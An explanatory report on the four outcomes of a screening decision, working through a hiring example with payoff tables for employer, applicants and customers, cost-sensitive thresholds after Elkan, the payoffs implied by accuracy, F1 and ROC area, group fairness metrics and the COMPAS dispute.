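# Preferences over the four outcomes of a screening decision, and AI models as gatekeepers

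## The four outcomes of a screening decision and who gains from each

A screening decision lets a case through or turns it away before anyone knows for certain whether the case is suitable. Employers make such decisions about job applicants, banks about borrowers, email filters about messages, and AI companies about their own new models when these must pass a safety test before release. The gatekeeper is the person, rule or computer model that decides. Because it works from incomplete evidence, it lets in some unsuitable cases and turns away some suitable ones. A stricter standard lets in fewer unsuitable cases but turns away more suitable ones. How strict the standard should be depends on how bad each mistake is and how much good each correct decision does, and people on different sides of the decision disagree about these.

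The evaluator runs the screening and chooses its rule. The subject is the person or AI system being judged. Anyone else the decision affects, such as customers, co-workers or the public, is a third party. The evaluator can also be the gatekeeper, as when a shop owner reads every application herself, but often the two are separate. When a company buys screening software, the software is the gatekeeper, but the company is still the evaluator because it decides how strict the software should be.

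### Counting the outcomes

Two possible decisions and two possible truths make four outcomes. The table that counts them is the confusion matrix. It can have any number of categories, and *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, treats the two-by-two version as a special case whose cells have names of their own:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Rightly admitted (true positive) | Wrongly admitted (false positive) |
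| Rejected | Wrongly rejected (false negative) | Rightly rejected (true negative) |

Here "positive" always means admitted, but some fields use it for the opposite decision. In medicine, a positive result usually means that the test has found the disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, defines sensitivity as the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly marks positive. Security specialists also call the flagged case positive. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to a tool that classifies harmless content as malicious. A filter that blocks a harmless message has therefore produced a false positive by NIST's definition, but a false negative as the table above uses the term.

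Even papers on the same subject differ in which outcome they call positive. In *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which deals partly with credit scoring, a false negative is a borrower who gets the loan and cannot repay it. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), on mortgage applicants, defines the true positive rate as the share of non-defaulters whom the lender admits, and this report follows that usage. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses the code 1 for keeping a defendant in jail in its pretrial example and for granting the loan in its lending example. Anyone carrying an error rate from one paper to another should first check which decision it counts.

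### One screener at three settings

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a company that has room for as many good staff as it can find. Of these, 400 are suitable and 600 are not. The share of suitable cases, here 40%, is the base rate. A piece of screening software estimates for each applicant the probability that he or she is suitable, and the company picks a threshold, the lowest estimate at which an applicant gets in. It can choose among three thresholds:

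| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly admitted | 240 | 320 | 380 |
| Wrongly admitted | 48 | 120 | 270 |
| Wrongly rejected | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| Rightly rejected | 552 | 480 | 330 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 20% | 45% |
| Precision | 83% | 73% | 58% |

The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener admits, which is 240 out of 400 at the strict setting. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the screener admits, which is 48 out of 600 at that setting. Precision is the share of admitted applicants who are suitable, which is 240 of the 288 admitted at that setting.

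All three columns use the same software with different thresholds. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the three settings are points on it. *How Costly is Noise?* includes such a curve for VantageScore 3.0, a commercial credit score, among people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. It counts an applicant as a defaulter if some debt other than a mortgage was at least 90 days overdue two years later. Somebody had to choose that definition, just as somebody has to define "suitable" in the hiring example.

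In the example, the company also knows how many of the rejected applicants would have done well, which no real employer knows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a lender, similarly, cannot observe whether someone it turned down would have repaid.

Which of these figures a person looks at depends on their role in the decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that rates calculated among people with the same true outcome are closer to the view of the people being judged, while rates calculated among people who received the same decision are closer to the view of the decision maker. A suitable applicant wants to know the chance of being hired, which is 60%, 80% or 95%. The employer sees only the people it has hired and wants to know how many of them will prove suitable.

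Precision also depends on what share of applicants are suitable, though the other two rates need not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about diagnostic tests, whose error rates are fairly stable while the meaning of a positive result changes with how common the disease is. Suppose the standard setting's rates stay at 80% and 20%, but only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable. The screener now admits 80 suitable and 180 unsuitable people, so precision drops from 73% to 31% even though the software is no worse.

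Precision is highest at the strict setting, and the true positive rate is highest at the loose one. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is highest at the standard setting (80%, compared with 79.2% for strict and 71% for loose). These measures don't yet establish which setting is best, because choosing one requires somebody to put a value on the outcomes.

### What each outcome is worth to each party

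A payoff table consists of four numbers, one for each outcome, which express what that outcome is worth to one party. In the running example the parties have these tables:

| | Employer | Applicants | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly admitted | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Wrongly admitted | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightly rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The employer gains from a good hire and loses twice as much from a bad one, because it pays for salary, training and eventually a second search. Applicants want the job whether or not they are suitable. Competent staff benefit customers a lot and incompetent staff annoy them, but customers do not pay to replace anyone. Each column has its own unit, so a 1 for the employer need not be the same amount of good as a 1 for an applicant.

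The zeros mean that each party's gains and losses are measured from its position when an applicant is rejected. A wrongful rejection can instead be recorded as a loss. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) does this in a lending example, where a borrower who would have repaid loses 1 if the bank refuses the loan. If the pool of applicants is fixed, subtracting 1 for each suitable person rejected ranks the settings exactly as adding 1 to the value of each suitable person admitted would, because the two totals differ by the same 400 points at every setting.

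A party's total is the count in each cell multiplied by that party's payoff for the cell, summed over the four cells. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) uses an invented factory to show that the payoffs can change which classifier is better. The factory makes electronic components, half of them long-lived and half short-lived, and must choose between two programs for sorting them. Program B sorts 75% of components correctly and program A only 62%, and most of the usual measures favour B. But putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a long-lived one loses the factory 335 units of money, against 35 for the opposite mistake, while a correct decision earns 165 for a short-lived component and 15 for a long-lived one. B makes the more expensive mistake with 18% of components and A with 15%. On average, the factory earns 3.5 per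 component with A and loses 3.5 with B. With a different set of payoffs and the same two confusion matrices, it earns more with B, 7.3 per component against 4.7.

Dyrland and colleagues go further and argue that a sum of this kind is the only acceptable score for comparing two such programs. Precision, they say, will rank some pairs wrongly whatever the payoffs are. Accuracy meets their standard because it is a sum of this kind, with a payoff of 1 for every correct decision and 0 for every mistake. Someone who picks the most accurate screener has therefore used a payoff table, perhaps without noticing.

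For the 1,000 applicants the totals are:

| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | **144** | 80 | −160 |
| Applicants | 288 | 440 | **650** |
| Customers | 432 | **520** | 490 |

Each party prefers a different threshold, shown in bold. Moving from strict to standard admits 152 more people, of whom 80 are suitable and 72 are not. The employer loses 64 (80 − 144 = −64), so it prefers the strict threshold, while the customers gain 88 (160 − 72 = 88). Moving from standard to loose admits another 210 people, of whom only 60 are suitable. The customers lose 30 from this step (120 − 150 = −30), and the employer loses 240. The applicants gain from both steps because they gain from every extra admission.

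The employer, the applicants and the customers can agree on the counts and on each applicant's estimated probability, and still want three different thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that decision makers and others often have conflicting goals that more data will not resolve.

Better prediction would help with part of the conflict, though. A perfect screener would admit all 400 suitable applicants and nobody else. The employer's total would be 400 and the customers' 800, the highest possible for each, so those two parties disagree only because the real screener makes mistakes. The applicants' total would be 400, less than the 650 they get under the imperfect screener's loose setting. They disagree with the employer about whether unsuitable people should get jobs at all, and better software can't resolve that.

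*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) offers some experimental support for this. It uses real loan records from Lending Club, with separate reward tables for a bank, its applicants and a regulator who cares about financial stability and access to credit for vulnerable groups. The researchers compared rules that serve a single goal with rules that compromise between goals. For the single-goal rules, stronger prediction models and more training data raised accuracy and profit but did not improve other measures, including fairness, by as much. The researchers made up the rewards from a stereotype of each party plus some random noise, so the experiment illustrates the conflict but does not measure how severe it is at any actual bank.

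Giving each party four numbers is also a simplification. According to Mitchell and colleagues, using such a table requires assuming that each decision can be valued separately and that the same outcome matters equally whoever it happens to. Neither assumption is quite true. Refusing a loan to one member of a family can affect whether another can repay, and refusing a loan for an education probably does more damage than refusing a loan of the same size for a holiday home. In the hiring example, an applicant with three other offers and an applicant with none both count as 1.

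### When getting in does harm

The applicants' table above is based on the assumption that admission is good for anyone who gets it, which is sometimes about right. Mitchell and colleagues give release before trial and admission to college as cases where the people being judged may prefer one decision whatever the truth about them. Vineis and colleagues assume the same in the harshest version of their loan experiment, where the applicant wants approval however likely they are to repay, while the bank values approval only when it expects full repayment.

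Lending is also where the supposition most obviously fails. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model how a loan affects both sides. If the borrower repays, the bank makes a profit and the borrower's credit score rises. If the borrower defaults, the bank takes a loss and the score falls. The paper treats a refusal as no change because a rejected application harms a credit score far less than a default does. *Beyond Incompatibility* adds that a borrower who defaults may also face financial penalties, eviction and a lasting bad credit record.

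A job can go the same way. Someone leaves a secure position for a new one, turns out to be unable to do it, and is out of work four months later. So let a wrongly admitted applicant lose 1 instead of gaining 1, and leave everything else alone:

| Applicants' total | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any admission is worth +1 | 288 | 440 | **650** |
| A wrongful admission is worth −1 | 192 | **200** | 110 |

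Applicants now prefer the standard setting, as customers do, and loose drops from their best setting to their worst. Standard is only slightly better for them than strict, however, and the ranking depends on how much an applicant loses by being dismissed. If the loss is less than 0.4, loose is still best for applicants as a group. If it is above about 1.1, strict is best for them, as it is for the employer.

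A total for all applicants also obscures a difference between the suitable and unsuitable ones. The 400 suitable applicants still do best under the loose setting, where 380 of them get jobs. The 600 unsuitable applicants, as a group, now do best under the strict setting, where only 48 are hired and then dismissed. An applicant who knew only that 40% of the pool is suitable would narrowly prefer the standard setting, where the average payoff per person is 0.2, compared with 0.192 under the strict setting.

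Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use these same two tables for the people under judgement. Any admission is worth +1 to the subject in one table, while in the other it is worth +1 if the subject is suitable and −1 if not. Their example of the second is a medical treatment that can save the life of a patient who has the disease but has severe side effects for one who does not. They also let the subject's payoffs take any values but place two conditions on the evaluator's, a difference that holds well beyond hiring. Admitting a suitable case must be worth more to the evaluator than rejecting it, and rejecting an unsuitable case must be worth more than admitting it. Otherwise the evaluator would have no reason to screen for suitability.

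The payoffs in the running example are illustrative. They are small round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and other numbers would change which gate each party prefers. In the hiring simulation of Gupta and colleagues, a successful hire brings the employer 50 and an unsuccessful one costs it 2.5, on the reasoning that a productive employee is worth far more than a hiring mistake costs. Applied to the 1,000 applicants, those payoffs give the employer 11,880 under the strict gate, 15,700 under the standard one and 18,325 under the loose one, so the employer would prefer the loose gate. Gupta and colleagues also present their constants as illustrative, and chose them partly so that neither side's interests would far outweigh the other's. The running example is therefore no evidence that employers in general want strict gates, because an employer's preference depends on how much a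 bad hire costs it relative to what a good hire brings in.

### Whose numbers should count

When the parties want different thresholds, someone has to decide whose payoffs set the rule. One option is to count only the evaluator's payoffs, as in cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning that has a short formula for calculating the evaluator's best threshold from them. With the original tables, the company would choose the strict threshold, and the resulting losses to applicants and customers would matter only if they reduced the company's own payoff, and only by that amount.

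Researchers who study fairness metrics put the subjects first and compare groups of them. For example, they check whether suitable women are accepted as often as suitable men. If not, they call for changing the rule, even if that leaves the evaluator somewhat worse off. Their comparisons usually leave out customers and other third parties. Welfare economists include everyone who gains or loses from the screening decision and combine their payoffs into a single ranking. The simplest method is to add the payoffs up, which makes sense only if an employer's gain and an applicant's gain can be measured in the same unit.

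## Cost-sensitive learning: weights set by the evaluator's costs

The employer in the running example loses twice as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one, so it has reason to turn away an applicant who is only slightly more likely than not to be suitable. An ordinary classifier would admit that applicant because it is trained to make as few mistakes as possible, with all mistakes counted equally. In cost-sensitive learning, the evaluator first specifies the cost of each outcome, then chooses the decision with the lower expected cost in each case.

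There is a good argument for basing the decision rule on the evaluator's costs, since the evaluator makes the decision, answers for it and bears the consequences of many of the mistakes. If the estimated probabilities are right, these costs also determine a single threshold without further judgement, and no other rule based on the same estimates has a lower average cost.

### Elkan's cost table

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory in terms of a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each combination of decision and truth. A cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the employer's table becomes:

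| Cost to the employer | Unsuitable | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Admit | 2 | −1 |

Elkan sets two "reasonableness" conditions on such a table. Admitting an unsuitable case must cost more than rejecting it, and rejecting a suitable case must cost more than admitting it. Wilms and Heitz set the same two conditions for their evaluator.

If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to admit everyone. The applicants' original table fails only this condition, because an unsuitable applicant also gains from getting the job. If only the second fails, the best policy is to reject everyone, as when a company has no work even for good staff. Elkan leaves to the reader the case where both fail, in which the evaluator should admit the people least likely to be suitable. A training scheme for people who lack the skills for a job might use an employer's screening software in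 this way.

### From four payoffs to one threshold

Suppose an applicant is suitable with probability p. The employer's expected payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2 if it admits the applicant and 0 if it rejects them. Admission is at least as good as rejection when 3p − 2 ≥ 0, so the employer's threshold is p = 2/3.

The same steps work for any table. Admission is at least as good as rejection when

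p × (rightly admitted) + (1 − p) × (wrongly admitted) ≥ p × (wrongly rejected) + (1 − p) × (rightly rejected).

Collecting the terms for suitable applicants on one side and those for unsuitable applicants on the other gives

p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L,

where G is what the party gains when the gate admits a suitable applicant instead of rejecting them (rightly admitted minus wrongly rejected), and L is what it loses when the gate admits an unsuitable applicant instead of rejecting them (rightly rejected minus wrongly admitted). Elkan's conditions say that G and L are both positive. Solving for p then gives the threshold:

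p ≥ L / (G + L).

| | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Customers | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Applicants | 1 | −1 | 0 (admit everyone) |

For the applicants, G + L is zero, so we can't divide by it in the last step, but the inequality before that step holds for every p. If a wrongful admission instead leaves an applicant worse off by 1, as in the example of the new hire who loses the job after four months, L becomes 1 and the applicants' threshold is 1/2.

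The counts from the three settings provide a check. Each looser setting admits everyone the stricter one did, plus a further group:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted at every setting | 240 | 48 | 83% |
| Added by the standard setting | 80 | 72 | 53% |
| Added by the loose setting | 60 | 150 | 29% |
| Rejected at every setting | 20 | 330 | 6% |

With a threshold of 67%, the employer wants only the first group and so prefers the strict setting. Customers, with a threshold of 33%, want the first two groups and prefer the standard setting. Applicants want all four groups, and the loose setting comes closest to that. These preferences match the earlier totals. But the shares are averages, so some of the 152 people whom the standard setting adds may have a better than two-thirds chance of being suitable. An employer who could set the software anywhere would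 set it at exactly two-thirds and hire those people too.

The formula also explains why the loose setting did better under the payoffs of Gupta and colleagues, which were 50 for a good hire and −2.5 for a bad one. With those payoffs, hiring someone is worthwhile if their chance of being a good hire is above 2.5/52.5, or about 5%. The people rejected by the loose setting are slightly above that threshold on average, so this employer would do best to hire all 1,000.

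All this assumes that the employer can decide about each applicant separately. If it has only 100 posts, it should hire the 100 applicants with the highest scores, and the threshold matters only if some of them score below it.

### Changes to the table that leave the decisions alone

Elkan notes that no decision changes if we multiply every entry by the same positive number, which changes the unit, or add the same number to every entry, which changes the starting point. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use a more general version of the addition rule, where we can add one constant to both entries for suitable cases and a different constant to both entries for unsuitable ones. G and L are differences within those pairs, so the constants cancel.

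The four payoffs therefore affect the decisions only through the ratio of L to G. An employer with payoffs of +1 and −2 should hire the same people as one with payoffs of +1,000 and −2,000, but the second employer should pay a thousand times as much for better software.

Total value depends on more than the ratio. Subtracting 1 from both entries for suitable applicants in the employer's table makes a good hire worth 0 and a wrongful rejection −1. The totals for the three settings change from 144, 80 and −160 to −256, −320 and −560. The ranking and the gaps stay the same, but screening now seems to lose money at every setting. If a recruitment drive then brings in 100 more suitable applicants and the strict setting admits 60 of them, the company gains 60 by the original table but loses 40 by the altered one, because each of the 40 it rejects counts as −1. Either table can be used to set the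 threshold, but only the original is useful for deciding whether the drive was worth it.

### Costs and benefits with different baselines

Elkan recommends thinking in benefits, measured from the evaluator's position before the decision, because people who think in costs can easily measure entries from different starting points. His example is the cost table supplied with the German credit dataset, a widely used set of records on loan applicants. In the table, lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. But no money moves when a bank refuses a loan, whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The table's compiler entered the bank's missed profit of 1 as if the bank had paid it out.

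Elkan shows the problem by comparing two groups of four customers. The first group has one customer of each type. The bank earns 1 on the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, so it ends up 4 worse off. In the second group, all four customers borrow and repay, so the bank ends up 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the published table gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

This mistake doesn't change whom the bank should lend to. The published table is the correct one with 1 subtracted from both entries for people who would repay, which is one of the harmless changes above. With either table, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is at least 5/6. Elkan's totals differ because his two sets of customers contain different numbers of good borrowers.

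Counting the missed profit twice leads to bad decisions. Suppose the employer enters +1 for hiring a good applicant and −1 for rejecting one, even though all it loses by the rejection is the +1. G becomes 2 and the threshold falls to 1/2, so the employer switches to the standard setting and makes 80 instead of 144. The −1 belongs in the table only if the rejection does further harm, for instance because the applicant goes to work for a competitor.

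### Moving the threshold or reweighting the training data

An evaluator can apply a cost table after training, by moving the threshold, or before it, by changing how much each past case counts. In Ling and Sheng's rule for the second method, the evaluator keeps the usual threshold of 1/2 and multiplies the number of unsuitable cases in the training data by L/G. The employer would therefore count every unsuitable past applicant twice. An applicant whose true odds of being suitable are 2 to 1 then appears to have even odds, so a 50% threshold on the altered data is equivalent to a 67% threshold on the original. In theory the two methods give the same decisions.

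Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold afterwards, because reweighting had little effect on the standard methods of the time. More recent evidence suggests that reweighting can do harm. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in photographs, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. They also trained networks without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, even though only the weighted networks had been trained to minimise that loss. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for pictures of cats. The resulting classifications improved only slightly in five comparisons and not at all in the other two.

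They attribute this to heavy weights shrinking the differences a network learns from. With two classes and a weight of 99, the best prediction is 98% for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 60% chance, so telling the two patients apart does little to reduce the training loss. But a weight of 99 is extreme, and the employer's weight of 2 would shrink the differences far less.

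Moving the threshold has its own weakness, because it relies on the probabilities being calibrated. This means that about 70% of the applicants to whom the software gives a 70% chance of being suitable turn out to be suitable. If the software is overconfident and only half of those it scores at 67% are suitable, the employer would still hire them at its threshold and lose an average of 0.5 on each.

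Altering the training data is one cause of bad calibration. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the average gap between predicted and actual shares on five datasets. Without any correction for class imbalance, the gap was 5.2 percentage points. Reweighting raised it only to 5.8, but discarding cases from the larger class until the two were equal raised it to 18.6. On the most imbalanced dataset, discarding cases raised the gap from under 1 point to almost 40, mostly because only about 50 training cases were left. Adding synthetic cases to the smaller class raised the average gap to 6.1 points, but fitting a simple correction on held-out data then reduced it to 2.1.

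An evaluator can also skip the formula, try out thresholds on past cases and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng point out that this only requires the model to rank the cases correctly. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, does this with the German credit data. Labelling applicants as bad risks when their estimated chance of default was above 50% cost the bank 232 units on the test cases, while the tuned threshold of 2% cost 134. Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. (A comment in the tutorial's code gives 1/5, the ratio of the two costs, and attributes it to Elkan.) The gap between 2% and 17% suggests that the model is poorly calibrated, although the best threshold is also hard to estimate from only 1,000 records. When the threshold was tuned on the same cases used to train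 the model, overfitting raised it to 28%.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) emphasises that even perfectly calibrated software can give poor estimates for individuals. Suppose the software gives each of 100 applicants a 60% chance of being suitable, and 60 of them are. It is calibrated for this group, and the employer rejects them all. But the group might consist of 50 people with relevant experience, of whom 45 are suitable, and 50 without, of whom 15 are. Hiring the 50 with experience would have earned the employer 35. Elkan's rule makes the best use of the estimates it receives, but better estimates might have led to better decisions.

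Reweighting still has a use when the software outputs only "admit" or "reject", with no probability to compare with a threshold.

### When costs vary from case to case

If we use one table for all applicants, we assume that every bad hire costs the same. In Elkan's counterexample, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment. It earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud.

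The derivation still works if the bank repeats it for each payment, so *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each record its own threshold. For a payment of $50, G is 21 and L is 70, so the bank should approve when the payment is at least 77% likely to be legitimate. For $1,000, G is 40 and L is 1,020, so the threshold is 96% and the bank should refuse a payment that is 90% likely to be legitimate.

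Accounting for differences in cost between cases is easy when the cost is visible in advance, like the amount of a payment. But an employer can't tell beforehand which bad hire will cost a month's salary and which will lose it a major client. One option for such costs is to train with a separate weight for each case, but the results are mixed. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), this kind of training lowered costs by 14.5% on one real dataset, raised them by 6.6% on another and made almost no difference on two more. The largest gain, 20%, came on artificial data in which the costs were easy to predict from each case's features. The paper tentatively concludes that such training helps to the extent that costs are predictable.

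### The payoffs behind common scores

Many evaluators choose whichever software scores best on a standard measure, without ever writing down a table. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the conferences, and the area under the ROC curve was the most common at the third, a health conference.

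Accuracy is a fixed weighting of the four cells, with G equal to L and a threshold of 1/2. An employer who maximised it would choose the standard setting. The true positive rate is also a fixed weighting, with 1 for each suitable applicant admitted and 0 for every other outcome. It makes no sense to maximise it alone, because admitting everyone gives a perfect score.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It equals twice the number rightly admitted, divided by that same figure plus the number of mistakes of both kinds. In the example it is 0.70 at the strict setting, 0.76 at the standard one and 0.72 at the loose one. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated probabilities the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 achievable. If 0.76 is the best achievable here, the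 threshold is 0.38, which values the loss from a bad hire at about 0.6 of the gain from a good one, whereas the employer values it at twice the gain. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 1/2, so maximising F1 never gives the loss from a bad hire more weight than the gain from a good one.

The implied payoffs also change with the applicant pool. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable and the software's error rates stay the same, the best of the three F1 scores is 0.52, at the strict setting. The threshold falls to 0.26, and the implied loss from a bad hire falls to about 0.35 of the gain from a good one, even though the company's costs have not changed. Lipton and colleagues show that the same case can pass in one batch and fail in another, depending on the other cases in the batch. They also show that if the software cannot tell cases apart at all, maximising F1 means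 admitting everyone.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested four types of model on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic, and found that moving the threshold raised F1 by 0.06 on average. The benefit varied a lot. One type of model gained nothing on a popular fraud dataset but gained the most of the four across the 45 tasks. Calibration error did not predict which models would benefit. This is partly to be expected, because the best threshold for F1 is usually below 1/2 even when calibration is perfect. The result does not mean that calibration is unimportant for minimising costs.

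The area under the ROC curve averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates. It equals the chance that the software scores a random suitable applicant above a random unsuitable one. For the example it is about 0.86 if straight lines join the points. Because the area covers all thresholds, it can't be used to choose between them, and software with a larger area can still be worse for a particular evaluator. Suppose a rival product, at the same three false positive rates, admits 50%, 85% and 98% of suitable applicants instead of 60%, 80% and 95%. Its area is larger, at 0.87, but the employer's best total falls from 144 to 104, while the customers' best total rises from 520 to 560. Dyrland and colleagues explain that only the point on the curve where the evaluator will operate matters. If one curve lies entirely above another, its software is better for every reasonable table,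 but if the curves cross, comparing their areas doesn't show which is better.

The statistician David Hand raised another objection in 2009. For calibrated scores, the area is equivalent to an average loss over many possible cost ratios, where the weight of each ratio depends on how often the software gives the corresponding score. The area therefore weights the same mistakes differently for two products. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) describes Hand's remedy, the H measure, for which the researcher fixes one set of weights for all products. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's assumptions arbitrary and reports that defenders of the area have justified it under other assumptions. Flores and colleagues find the area useful when an evaluator must fill a fixed number of places but doesn't yet know how many. The area is thus a reasonable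 measure of how well software ranks people, but it is a poor substitute for a cost table.

Evaluators often say they don't know their costs precisely. To test how much this matters, Dyrland and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with known payoffs and counted how often different measures ranked the worse one higher. Accuracy did so in 8.7% of pairs, the lowest rate among the standard measures they tried. With a payoff table containing random errors, typically a tenth of the range between the best and worst payoffs, the rate was only 4%. The exact figures depend on which payoffs and classifiers the researchers assumed to be common, but rough costs seem to be better than none. An evaluator who knows only a range of plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, can average the losses over that range, as Flores and colleagues do. Estimating the costs is a separate problem, as is the possibility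 that applicants will change their behaviour in response to the rule.

### Whose costs go into the table

The main objection to cost-sensitive learning is that it doesn't specify whose costs to use. Ling and Sheng write that the cost table can come from experts or other methods, and that researchers usually take it as given. Autor and colleagues note that the preferences behind a diagnostic system might be those of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that builds it. That list leaves out patients, who have the most at stake. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Men weigh these harms differently, so no single threshold suits them all.

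The mathematics works for any party's table, so the theory itself isn't biased towards employers. The company can enter the customers' payoffs and get 1/3, or combine several parties' payoffs into one table if it can express them in a common unit. But whoever runs the screening chooses the table, and an employer that loses from bad hires but not from wrongful rejections has little reason to enter anyone else's payoffs. Some demands also don't fit into such a table. It values each decision separately, so it can't represent the complaint that suitable women get in less often than suitable men.

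## Fairness metrics: weights set by comparing groups

At the standard setting, the employer's software rejects 80 suitable people, and the totals so far don't show whether they come mostly from one group. Suppose the 1,000 applicants form two groups of 500, with 250 suitable people in group A and 150 in group B. The software might admit 230 of the suitable people in A (92%) and 90 of those in B (60%), or it might admit 200 and 120 (80% of the suitable people in each group). Either way, 320 suitable people get in, and every party's total stays the same as long as the number of wrongful admissions does.

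Researchers who work on fairness metrics have a good argument against the 92% and 60% split. A suitable person in group B can do the job as well as a suitable person in group A, but is five times as likely to be rejected (40% against 8%). The employer's luck averages out over 1,000 decisions, but an applicant gets only one, and if other employers buy the same software, the people it misjudges may get the same answer everywhere. A sum of payoffs doesn't reflect any of this. On this view, the evaluator must also compare the four outcomes between groups, because a good total doesn't justify one group bearing most of the mistakes.

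### Four metrics and whose complaint each one answers

If the software admits 80% of the suitable people in each group, the counts at the standard setting might split like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly admitted | 200 | 120 |
| Wrongly admitted | 50 | 70 |
| Wrongly rejected | 50 | 30 |
| Rightly rejected | 200 | 280 |

A fairness metric is a statistic of these counts that someone compares between the groups. Four comparisons are common:

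| | Other names | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal admission rates | Statistical parity, demographic parity | 50% | 38% |
| Equal true positive rates | Equality of opportunity | 80% | 80% |
| Equal error rates (true and false positive rates both equal) | Equalized odds, error rate balance | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Equal precision | Predictive parity | 80% | 63% |

Requiring equal admission rates addresses a group's complaint that its members get fewer of the jobs. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a rough version of this metric in US employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 76% of group A's, which is below the threshold even though the company's software makes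 mistakes at the same rates in both groups.

Suitable applicants may care less about their group's share of jobs than about their own chances, and equal true positive rates address that concern. Equal error rates also protect unsuitable applicants. If any job is good for them, they want the same chance of being admitted by mistake as unsuitable applicants in the other group. If wrongful admission ends in dismissal, a higher false positive rate exposes a larger share of them to that harm.

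Equal precision mainly addresses the concern of the employer, who wants hires from each group to be equally likely to be competent. In the example, precision is lower for group B. With payoffs of +1 and −2, the employer makes 100 on its hires from group A and loses 20 on its hires from group B, so it has a financial reason to demand more of applicants from group B. Hires from group B also have a grievance if their colleagues know the figures and assume they are less competent.

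*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, sorts the metrics into three families. Independence means equal admission rates, and separation means equal error rates. Sufficiency means equal precision and, among rejected people, an equal share who are suitable. The example meets neither requirement of sufficiency. Precision differs between the groups, and 20% of the people rejected from group A are suitable, compared with about 10% of those rejected from group B.

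### The COMPAS dispute

The modern argument over these metrics grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. To put its results in the terms used here, treat a low score (1 to 4) as admission and a defendant with no new arrest as suitable. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* then give:

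| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score (wrongly rejected) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (wrongly admitted) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where the two groups are close, and argued that a high score meant much the same for everyone. Each side was right about its own metric, but ProPublica replied that Northpointe's showed how COMPAS looked to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

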